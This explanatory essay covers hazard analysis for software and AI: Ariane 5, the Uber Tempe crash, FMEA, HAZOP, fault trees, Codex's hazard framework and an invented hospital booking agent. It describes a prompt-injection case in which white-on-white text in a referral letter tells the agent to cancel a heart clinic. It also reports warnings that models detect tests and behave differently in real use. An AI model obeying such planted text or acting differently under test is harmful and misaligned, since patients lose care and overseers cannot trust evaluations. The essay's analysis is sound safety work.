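# Hazard analysis for software and AI: what a system is for, how it fails, and what it does after failing

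## Three questions engineers ask before a system is used

Hazard analysis means finding out, before anyone uses a system, how it could hurt people or destroy things they value. Engineers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power do it routinely. Their methods differ, but all of them address three questions: what is the system for, how can it fail, and what does it do after it fails? Software developers have asked these questions less consistently, and people inside the artificial intelligence (AI) industry now disagree in public about whether AI developers ask them enough. The loss of a European rocket in 1996 is a useful first example because all three questions had poor answers.

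### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES appointed the independent Ariane 5 Inquiry Board to find out why. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the explosion to a piece of software that was serving no purpose at the time.

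Ariane 5 steered by an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit calculated which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving, and sent the results to the main computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

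One part of the software aligned the unit on the ground. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4, presumably because nobody wanted to change code that worked.

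During the climb, this leftover function computed a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point value to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The number was now too large for the 16-bit format, so the conversion raised an exception, the signal a program gives when it cannot complete an operation. The unit's specification required it to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the circumstances in memory, and shutting down the processor.

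The standby unit shut down first. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason and then sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The main computer treated this as flight data and commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not happened. The nozzles swung to their extreme position, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces broke it apart.

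The software was designed to align a stationary platform on a different rocket. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against its planned flight. They had also decided in 1992 to replace the unit with a simulated version in the full-system simulations. The board thought a ground test with realistic signals would have exposed the problem.

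The engineers had done some work on the second question. They looked for conversions that could overflow, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin. That was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data.

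The answer to the third question was "shut down", and the board considered this the decision that "finally proved fatal". Shutting down makes sense when a component has burnt out at random, since the standby unit is probably still fine, but not when both units share a design error. The unit also could not restart, because it could not work out the rocket's attitude again in mid-flight. Because of the shutdown rule, an overflow in a function that nobody needed caused the loss of what the board called "two still healthy critical units". The board recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best estimate. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists corrective measures that include switching off the alignment function after lift-off and removing the processor shutdown.

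### What the words mean

Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" to mean different things, though the words mean much the same in ordinary speech. Usage varies somewhat between industries. Flight 501 provides an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | On flight 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An outcome that the people affected do not accept, such as injury, destroyed records or a missed diagnosis | The destruction of the rocket and its payload |
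| Hazard | A state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside it are bad enough | The main computer steering by false attitude data |
| Risk | How likely a loss is, taken together with how bad it would be | A very bad loss, which the designers' reasoning made look very unlikely |
| Fault | A defect in a system or its design, which may lie dormant | The unprotected number conversion |
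| Error | A wrong internal state that a fault produces | A value too large for its format |
| Failure | The moment at which a system or part stops delivering the service it is there to deliver | The unit ceasing to supply attitude data |
| Failure mode | A particular way in which a part or function can fail | Sending diagnostic data in place of attitude data |
| Common-cause failure | The failure of several parts or safeguards for one shared reason | Both units stopping because of the same software |

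A fault can be present for years without causing a failure. The one in Ariane 5's software had flown on Ariane 4 without harm, because that rocket's trajectory never produced a large enough number to trigger it. Different failure modes also need different defences. A main computer that can handle a unit going silent may still steer by nonsense if a failed unit sends it in a believable format.

Designers can control hazards, but whether a hazard leads to a loss also depends on conditions they do not control. False attitude data destroyed the rocket because the rocket was moving fast through dense air. The designers could not change the air, but they could have kept the main computer from acting on data that contained no attitude information.

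Safety and reliability are also different properties. Reliability is the ability of a system to perform its required function for the required time, and safety is freedom from losses that people do not accept. The shutdown mechanism on flight 501 was reliable, since it detected the exception and carried out its specified steps in both units, but the shutdown caused the loss of the rocket. The computer scientist Michael Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, mentions an opposite case, in which a nuclear power station's control system shut down the reactor after someone installed a software update on a connected data-collection system. A station that stops generating because of an update elsewhere is unreliable, but the event was safe because engineers want a reactor shut down when something looks wrong. Both systems responded to trouble by stopping, and whether that is safe depends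 on what the stopped system was doing.

### Where the habit came from

The habit of asking these questions in advance began with military equipment. The radios and radars of the Second World War depended on vacuum tubes that often burnt out, and the American armed forces spent the late 1940s and the 1950s learning to predict and reduce such breakdowns. A US military procedure of 1949 described failure modes and effects analysis, which works through the ways each part can fail. In the 1960s engineers extended this work from breakdowns to accidents. Bell Laboratories developed fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of causes, for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The British company ICI developed structured reviews of chemical plants. Engineers could not wait for a nuclear missile or a chemical plant to have an accident and learn from it, so they had to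 identify possible accidents in advance.

Releasing first and repairing later was a sensible way to develop commercial software, because a program does not wear out, a corrected copy costs almost nothing to make, and for a long time a bug usually did no more than waste a customer's afternoon. But the organisers of a NATO conference in 1968 chose the phrase "software engineering" as a provocation, to suggest that programmers should build on the theory and practice of the established branches of engineering. According to Jackson, the participants hardly looked at the practice they had come to emulate, and the aspiration was still largely unfulfilled forty years later.

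### The case for carrying it over

Neal Snooke explains in *Lessons from Engineering* (2010) that hardware engineers have to assume something will fail, because physical parts wear out. They therefore contain failures and assess the worst effects at the design stage. Software doesn't wear out, so its developers lost the reason to do this work. But software still fails, either through flaws that were there from the start or because its surroundings change, as they did for the alignment code when it moved from one rocket to another.

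Developers usually answer that they test. Snooke replies that tests cover a tiny sample of what a program can do, mostly its normal behaviour. He adds that once developers have used the results to fix the program, passing those same tests is no longer good evidence of its overall quality. Outside the tested region, the software may be little better than when it first ran. He wants to supplement testing with an analysis that is less precise but covers more. The analyst marks a value as "faulty" without saying what the wrong value is, follows it through the design, and sees which functions it could damage. This cannot show that a program is correct, but it can show before release that a fault in some minor feature could wipe out data that users have entered.

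The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board reached a similar position after investigating the rocket's failure. It preferred to presume that software was faulty until someone showed it to be correct, which was the reverse of the programme's approach.

There are good objections to asking these questions about software. Snooke concedes that almost any software fault can have almost any effect, whereas a mechanical part tends to fail in a few characteristic ways. He also concedes that doing the analysis by hand is so tedious and expensive that only the most safety-critical projects had been able to justify it, though he hoped better design tools would automate it. Jackson raises a deeper objection. He thinks the established branches of engineering succeed because they specialise. A community designs one class of artefact for decades, for a restricted context, and accumulates designs that work. A pendulum clock,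 for example, works well on land but not on a ship. Jackson seems to be right, so copying aviation's worksheets without its decades of nearly identical aeroplanes will probably bring less than people hope, and only modest results at first. The questions are still worth asking, because the engineers of flight 501 could have answered them with information they already had.

### The question in 2026

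The argument reached the newspapers in October 2026, after David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In his three and a half years there, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. He explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", writing that "the time for trial and error is over", as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He was criticizing iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for the old software habit of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear.

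In an NPR interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the habit had worked well for chatbots, but that companies now build agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text. He wants AI companies to work more like a commercial airport or a nuclear power station. A mechanic who has slept badly may tick the wrong box, but the aeroplane still flies safely because other safeguards catch the mistake. The essay goes further in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, arguing that AI laboratories work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than those industries, even though an irreversible loss of control would do more harm than any single meltdown.

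OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Monitoring is the kind of layer Robinson asks for. But we would still need to know which failures each safeguard can catch, and whether one cause could disable several at once.

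The same difficulty applies to Robinson's example of the tired mechanic, who makes one independent mistake, the kind that redundancy is very good at catching. Flight 501 also had redundancy, but both units failed for the same reason within a twentieth of a second. If a company uses one copy of an AI model to check another's work, the second copy may likewise fail for the same reason as the first. Layers help to the extent that they fail for different reasons, and finding those reasons takes analysis.

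Whether that analysis can work for AI is less clear, because the methods take five things for granted:

1. They start from a stated purpose, while the developer of a general-purpose model, an AI model built for many tasks, leaves most of those tasks unspecified.
2. Many of them go through a system part by part, which requires separable parts, and the behaviour of a neural network arises from an enormous quantity of numbers acting together.
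3. Calculating a risk requires known failure rates, and a model that its developer replaces every few months may never build up a long enough record.
4. Planning for failure usually requires a safe state, a condition that the system can enter after a failure and in which it does no further harm, and an agent that halts halfway through a task may leave damage behind.
5. Relying on test results requires a system whose tests can be trusted, and Robinson warns in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently in real use.

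### A hospital appointment agent

The methods are easier to judge on a concrete example. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, built on a general-purpose model from an outside developer, to manage its outpatient appointments. The agent reads each referral letter from a family doctor, works out which clinic the patient needs and how soon, and books a slot. It also moves and cancels appointments when a patient asks or a consultant is away.

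The agent can read the referral letters, the clinic calendars, and each patient's contact details and existing appointments. It cannot read test results or the rest of the medical record. It can create, move and cancel entries in the hospital's scheduling database, and every change automatically triggers a text message or letter to the patient. It cannot open extra clinics or alter clinical notes.

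Many people rely on the agent. Patients who have heard nothing assume they are still in the queue. Family doctors consider a referral the hospital's responsibility once they have sent the letter. Clinic staff prepare for the patients on the day's list and cannot tell if someone is missing from it. The booking clerks used to read every letter but now see only those the agent passes to them.

The hospital wants to avoid three losses:

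- A patient comes to harm because a diagnosis or treatment arrives too late.
- The appointment records vanish or become so corrupted that staff cannot reconstruct who was due where.
- Private medical information reaches someone who has no right to it.

An urgent referral that sits in the system without an appointment is a hazard in the sense defined above. It leads to the first loss if the lump is malignant and the patient does not ring to ask what has happened. The hospital controls neither of those things, but it does control how long an urgent letter can wait before a member of staff looks at it.

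## What the system is for: intended use, operating conditions and misuse

The hospital has listed its losses but has not yet said what the agent is for. An engineer would ask for a statement of use, a page or two that sets out the system's purpose, its users, the people it affects and the conditions in which its maker claims it works. Makers of medical devices write one for every product. The international standard for managing the risks of these devices is ISO 14971. Its current edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), also covers software that serves as a medical device. Under the standard, the manufacturer first documents the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies the characteristics that affect safety, lists the hazards and estimates the risks. It then decides which risks are acceptable and reduces the others.

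Each step of a hazard analysis depends on the one before. For example, a thermometer that reads half a degree too low is a nuisance in a family bathroom, but the same fault could kill someone on a ward where nurses watch chemotherapy patients for the first sign of infection. The analyst cannot determine the severity of the fault, or how often anyone will rely on the reading, from the thermometer alone.

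### Writing down the use and the misuse

A guide for medical device makers, *Begin Your Risk Analysis with Intended Use and Foreseeable Misuse*, bases the statement of intended use on the medical purpose, the patients and users, the part of the body, the place of use and the way the device works. Each detail gives the analyst something to ask about. If the device is for adults, for example, the analyst can ask what happens when a nurse uses it on a child.

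ISO 14971 first defined foreseeable misuse in its 2019 edition. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, quotes the definition as use that the manufacturer did not intend, but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The definition does not depend on who is at fault. A warning in the manual may settle that question, but it does not make the behaviour less predictable.

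It is less clear how far the definition extends. The Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who disables the alarms on a respirator because they distract people, and classifies this as "abnormal use", along with gross negligence and sabotage. But it is easy to predict that staff will silence an annoying alarm, and the guide for device makers counts abnormal use as a kind of misuse. It seems more sensible to include the technician's action in the safety analysis and have the security team handle sabotage.

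The EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their risks, defines intended purpose and foreseeable misuse similarly, with two additions. It bases the intended purpose on everything the provider supplies, including sales material as well as the instructions for use. If a brochure says that an appointment agent "spots the patients who can't wait", the provider may have made identifying urgent patients part of the intended purpose. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse also includes behaviour that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a family doctor's letter-writing software could send the appointment agent referrals unlike any that booking clerks have seen.

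### Harm from a system that works as designed

A system can be inadequate to a situation it meets even if its maker has stated its intended use carefully and every part works. The car industry has a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), which calls the subject "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that come from gaps in the specification, or from sensors and software that work as designed but not well enough. According to the catalogue entry at SFS, the Finnish standards body, the standard applies where safety depends on a car's picture of its surroundings, and it includes foreseeable misuse. It excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which the entry at GlobalSpec calls "feature abuse".

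A death in Tempe, Arizona, shows why such a standard is necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also records the operating conditions that Uber had set. The system could be used in any lighting, but only at up to 45 mph on roads that Uber had mapped beforehand, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The car was operating within all of these conditions. It was on its second lap of a mapped route, on a dry road under street lights, and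 the system reported no sensor faults.

The software predicted an object's path from its past movement and a typical goal for its type. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. But Uber's engineers had given pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, and Herzberg was not. The software could still have predicted her path from her past movement if it had steadily recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". With each switch it discarded her past movement and treated her as a new object that was initially standing still.

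The software computed 1.2 seconds before impact that the pedestrian was in the car's path. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and after that not to brake hard if a collision was already unavoidable. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber's design, in the NTSB's words, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers said they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. The company had trained them for this. So people at Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed outside crosswalks, but the software still assumed they would not.

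Uber also assumed that the test driver would be attentive. Its procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also faulted Herzberg for crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona for its oversight of testing. But it called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that has done its job well for hours. That makes the distraction a foreseeable misuse, as the medical standard defines the term. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had reduced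 the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash.

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid interference with Uber's own driving system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Fortune reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim about an accident it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would respond to another unusual pedestrian.

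### The hospital agent's statement of use

The earlier description of the invented appointment agent said that it works out how soon a patient needs to be seen. That is too ambiguous for a statement of intended use. It could mean that the agent reads the priority a doctor has written in the letter, or that it assesses the symptoms itself, and these carry very different risks. The hospital chooses to have the agent read the doctor's priority.

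| Part of the statement | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Book, move and cancel outpatient appointments, following the priority in the referral letter and the hospital's booking rules |
| Outside the purpose | Judging symptoms, changing a doctor's priority, giving medical advice |
| Users | Booking clerks, clinic receptionists, and patients who ask to move or cancel an appointment |
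| People affected | Adult outpatients, family doctors, clinic staff |
| Operating conditions | Typed letters in English that state a priority; at most 400 letters a day; clinic calendars updated within the past hour; a booking clerk on duty |
| When a condition does not hold | The agent makes no booking and passes the letter to a clerk |
| First foreseeable misuse | Staff ask the agent how urgent a symptom is |
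| Second foreseeable misuse | Family doctors mark routine referrals as urgent because the queue is long |

Someone or something needs to check each operating condition. Uber's system would not start on an unmapped road, but the company left drivers to judge the weather. The hospital's software can easily check the age of a calendar and count letters, but it cannot detect whether the clerk on duty is at her desk or covering reception downstairs.

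The first misuse will probably happen within a week. A receptionist is on the phone with a worried man who has had chest pain since Tuesday. Finding a nurse would take ten minutes, so she asks the agent whether he can wait until the fourteenth. Because the agent runs on a general-purpose model, it may well give a fluent answer, though it has no access to his test results or the rest of his record. The hospital has to plan for that question even though its statement of intended use excludes it.

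In the second misuse, doctors exaggerate urgency to help their own patients, because they have learnt that letters marked "urgent" get earlier slots. The urgent slots then fill up, and the patient with a malignant lump waits behind people with sore knees. Booking clerks probably already know which practices exaggerate, just as Uber's test drivers knew where people crossed, so the hospital should ask them before it finishes the table.

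### Misuse and attack

Suppose someone sends in a referral letter that contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction for the agent to cancel every appointment in Thursday's heart clinic. The hospital can estimate how often doctors exaggerate by asking a consultant to reread a few hundred old letters. It has to think about attacks differently because they have no such stable frequency. An attacker who finds the one wording in a million that works will use it every time.

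In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) distinguishes safety analysis, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security analysis, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Safety engineers therefore begin with harm to people and estimate its severity and probability, while security engineers begin with threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Khlaaf doubts that security methods can find the harms an AI model causes, partly because threat scores are subjective and partly because common scoring schemes rate individual weaknesses and miss problems in the design as a whole.

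Khlaaf has a similar complaint about "red teaming". In computer security, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it produces something harmful, which she thinks is closer to stress testing. At the hospital, probing might reveal that the agent obeys hidden text, but not whether anyone would notice an empty heart clinic before Thursday.

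The two kinds of analysis still overlap. Khlaaf accepts that a threat can be a type of hazard, since an attack can make a system hurt people. For example, an agent that reads letters from strangers could wrongly cancel a clinic because of a hostile letter or a muddled one. The cancellation is dangerous either way, so the hospital should list both causes under the same hazard.

### The argument from generality

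The hospital could write its statement because it wanted the agent for one job. The developer of the underlying model is in a different position, and this suggests an argument against the whole approach:

1. Hazard analysis needs a defined purpose.
2. A general-purpose model has no defined purpose.
3. So nobody can apply hazard analysis to a general-purpose model.

The second premise is true of the model but not of most products that companies build with it, such as the appointment agent, which has a definite purpose. A developer could write that the model itself "answers questions and carries out tasks", but no analyst could derive a severity from that description. Usage policies help only a little, because they list what users must not do. Khlaaf agrees that the risks of such models have been "intractable" to evaluate without a defined operating range, because the models have so many applications.

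The first premise is too strong. Severity and likelihood depend on the use, as the thermometer example showed, but an analyst can begin without a list of functions by asking which losses people will not accept. So the argument holds only against analyses that start from the functions of a model considered on its own. There are three ways around it, but none covers everything.

The simplest approach is to analyse each deployment separately. Khlaaf wants a risk assessment for every intended use, and compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. She thinks requiring a model to be evaluated for every conceivable task first would be unproductive. This seems right for the hospital. But the hospital cannot see how the developer trained the model, and its analysis may no longer hold when the developer replaces the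 model. The analysis also won't find a fault that affects a bank, a school and a pharmacy at the same time because all three use the same model. And when someone at home asks a general chatbot about their chest pain, no deployer has written an intended-use statement that covers it.

Another way is to give the model an operating range. Standards for automated driving call this an operational design domain, and Khlaaf extends it to AI in general under five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (from training data to the user interface), the characteristics that anti-discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. Under the second heading she separates nine roles for a "human in the loop", because developers often put a person there without saying what that person should do. Uber's test driver had a clearly written role, so a clear role is not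 enough, but a vague one is surely worse. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* also extends the idea from driving to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk.

The range of operating conditions can be hard to enforce. A car can compare its position with a map, but a language model receives requests for medical advice and requests for poems through the same text box. A developer can train a second model to spot requests outside the range, but that model will make mistakes too. Setting a range also does not show that the system is adequate within it, since Uber's car failed under conditions that Uber had set.

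### Starting from losses: the Codex analysis

The remaining way is to start from losses, and OpenAI tried a version of this early on. Codex was a language model that it had trained on public code to write programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contained a first outline of a hazard analysis. The full method appeared a year later, when Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, set out four losses that could result from letting outside users query a model:

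- direct harm, such as injury or damage to property
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation
- discriminatory harm
- "consequential error", meaning a false belief or bad judgement that makes someone's life worse

The hazard analysis of Codex began with tests of what it could do. This reverses the usual order. Engineers assessing a conventional system already know roughly what it can do and how it fails, but nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, Codex handled relations between two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It failed every test of code that has to coordinate several processes at once.

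They then looked for hazards in six places: the applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They gave each hazard a severity from 1 to 4 (catastrophic, critical, major or minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Because they lacked data, they estimated the probabilities partly from the capability tests. Their simplified sample has three hazards.

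| Hazard | Rating before controls | Main controls | Rating after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps someone build an aerospace or weapons system | 1E | Limits on the rate of use and on nested functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code with built-in bias, such as a program that assumes only two genders | 2B | Usage policies, blocked completions, better choice of data | 2C |
| Codex continues faulty code with more faults | 2B | Automatic code checks, targeted training, documentation | 2C |

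On their scale, 2B means "Unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately", and 2C still requires senior managers to decide whether to accept the risk. So the method could produce an uncomfortable answer, which counts in its favour. In the weapons row, the controls lower the severity but not the probability, which is odd because a limit on use would seem to make a weapon harder to build, not less deadly. The change has no effect on the decision, since 1E and 3E both mean "acceptable with management review".

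That row also shows how a rating goes out of date. Codex got an E because it could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code, and coding models passed that limit long ago. Khlaaf and colleagues expected the risk to grow as the model advanced, and prescribed continuous evaluation. They also identified a hazard they called "falling asleep at the wheel", in which programmers come to trust the model and stop checking its work. This can happen even if the model never improves.

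Eight months later Khlaaf published her own criticism of the framework. She kept its losses and severity categories, but found its six sources too general to lead an analyst systematically to hazards, and its instructions unclear for models with many applications. Her five headings were an attempt to fix these problems. An analyst can learn from a list of losses that consequential error is bad, but has to examine a particular use to find out that a receptionist will ask about chest pain.

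By then she had also become wary of the word "alignment". She argues that matching a system to human intentions is a requirement like any other, and that safety work must also cover the harm a system can do when it meets its requirements. Uber's car is evidence for this, since it braked late by design. But she goes too far when she denies that alignment is part of safety at all. A system can hurt people by doing something its users never intended, and the 2022 analysis was right to look for hazards of that kind.

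More recent work often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases for the most advanced AI models. It defines the safety claim as one about deployment "in a given context", so a developer making that claim for a general-purpose model still has to specify the context.

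## How individual parts fail: worksheets, guide words and fault trees

The hospital's statement of use lets engineers say what counts as a failure. For example, booking an urgent patient as routine is a failure because the agent is supposed to follow the priority in the letter. Engineers have three classical methods for finding such failures in advance. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a part or function and works forward to the harm it could cause. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks at what passes between parts and how it could go wrong. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes.

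### Failure modes and effects analysis

An FMEA is a worksheet with one row for each failure mode. The team lists the system's functions and the ways each one can fail, then traces each failure to its effects. The analysis usually assumes that only one thing fails at a time, which keeps the work manageable but leaves out combinations of failures.

Each row also gets three ranks from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the worst effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how hard it would be to notice the failure before it does harm, so a 10 means probably nobody would. The product of the three is the risk priority number, and teams traditionally deal with the highest numbers first. Here are two rows for the appointment agent, shown as columns to fit the page.

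| Worksheet column | Urgent referral | Duplicate booking |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Follow the priority in the letter | Make one appointment per referral |
| Failure mode | The agent books an urgent patient as routine | The agent books the same patient twice |
| Cause | The doctor wrote "urgent" only in the last paragraph | The database answers slowly, so the agent sends the request again |
| Immediate effect | The patient gets a slot in four months' time | One patient holds two slots |
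| Final effect | A late diagnosis | A wasted slot and a puzzled patient |
| Existing control | The patient may ring to ask | A receptionist may spot it |
| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Occurrence | 3 | 8 |
| Detection | 7 | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 189 | 192 |
| Action | A nurse reads every letter the agent has classed as routine | The database refuses a second booking for the same referral |

The team has to consider this particular hospital to arrive at the 9. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. It rates scheduling "moderate" and healthcare "critical", so the appointment agent belongs in both tiers.

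The worksheet puts the duplicate booking ahead of the missed urgent patient, which is plainly the wrong way round. This happens because the worksheet multiplies ranks, which only put things in order. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but it isn't three times as bad. The product therefore depends on how the team labelled its scale. If the team had used 10 instead of 9 for a late cancer diagnosis, the first row would have scored 210 and moved to the top, with no change at the hospital. The scores are also less fine-grained than they look, since the thousand possible combinations of ranks give only 120 different products.

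Many teams avoid the worst results by requiring action on any row with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaces the product with a table, which gives each row a high, medium or low priority for action based on its three ranks. Other teams ignore detection and plot severity against probability on a grid, as the Codex analysis did. Its ratings combined a number and a letter, so they couldn't be multiplied.

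Severity can also guide the response to failures after release. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tried this on an early-stage AI system for auditing, using made-up company documents. Their monitors produced about 10,450 findings over 220 runs. Fixed rules sent the 243 more severe findings to people and the rest to automatic tracking. That saves a lot of reading, but a severity scale can only sort failures that someone has noticed. The researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, and the monitors could not tell those documents from the clean ones because defects in how the system's stages fitted together obscured the difference.

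### Hazard and operability studies

ICI's reviews of chemical plants grew into HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's drawings pipe by pipe and combines a short list of guide words with properties such as flow and pressure, to get "no flow" or "more pressure". For each combination, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and what would stop it. In software, the team examines data flows instead of pipes. The table applies six guide words to the bookings that the appointment agent sends to the scheduling database.

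| Guide word | What goes wrong | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The agent reads the letter, but no booking reaches the database | The patient waits for an appointment that does not exist |
| More | Two bookings arrive for one referral | Another patient loses a slot |
| Less | The booking arrives without its priority | The database treats it as routine |
| Other than | The booking carries another patient's number | A stranger gets a letter with private medical details |
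| Early | The agent books before the consultant's leave appears in the calendar | The patient turns up to an empty clinic |
| Late | The booking sits in a queue over a long weekend | Other patients take the urgent slots |

The "less" row describes a failure that is not in the worksheet. The agent reads the priority correctly, but the priority is lost in transit and an urgent patient ends up in a routine slot. A team that thought only about the agent's reading could easily overlook this. Working through the guide words is tedious, but it makes people consider events that none of them has seen.

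Guide words suit language models less well in one respect. A chemical engineer applying "other than" to a pipe can usually list the few substances that might be in it by mistake. A language model can produce a booking that is complete, on time and plausible but wrong in any number of ways, all of which come under "other than". The team needs someone who knows which mistakes matter, such as a booking clerk who remembers that two patients are called Margaret Hughes.

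*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) catalogues risk management strategies that don't rely on probabilities, including HAZOP and FMEA, for people who build systems on language models.

### Fault trees

Suppose the hospital acts on the worksheet and has a nurse read every letter the agent classed as routine. The hospital can use a fault tree to estimate how much this helps. The analyst writes the unwanted event, "the hospital misses an urgent patient", at the top and works down through its causes, connecting them with gates. The event above an OR gate happens if any cause below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

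The hospital's tree has an OR gate at the top with two branches. On one branch, the agent misclassifies the letter AND the nurse's check misses the error. On the other, a computer outage deletes the booking after everyone has done their job.

A cut set is a group of events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of them would prevent the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets: the agent's mistake together with the nurse's, and the outage by itself. Analysts closely examine cut sets with only one event, because no other safeguard would prevent the top event.

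Leaving aside whether anyone could know such figures, suppose that for each urgent referral:

- the agent misclassifies the letter with probability 0.01
- the nurse misses an urgent letter with probability 0.05
- an outage loses the booking with probability 0.0001

If the two mistakes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at the AND gate. At the OR gate the analyst adds the branches, since the chance of both happening at once is too small to matter:

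0.01 × 0.05 + 0.0001 = 0.0006

That is 12 missed patients in 20,000 urgent referrals. But the correct number to use at the AND gate is the probability that the nurse misses a letter *given that the agent has already got it wrong*. The letters that mislead the agent are probably the odd ones, where the doctor has buried the priority or written something vague like "soon, please". The nurse reads the same odd letter, and she can see that the agent has called it routine. Suppose she misses 40% of these letters:

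0.01 × 0.40 + 0.0001 = 0.0041

Now the hospital misses 82 patients instead of 12, but the diagram looks the same. An ordinary test of the nurse would not reveal the difference either. If she misses 40% of the difficult 1% of letters and about 4.6% of the rest, she misses 5% overall, the hospital's original figure.

This is a common-cause failure, since one badly written letter defeats both safeguards. The hospital can reduce the risk by hiding the agent's decision from the nurse until she has made her own, or by asking family doctors to state the priority in the first line of the letter.

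### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem when they borrowed redundancy from hardware. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and a voter selects the majority output. If the versions fail independently, the combined system should be far more reliable than any one of them. Variants of this idea were in use by the mid-1980s. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

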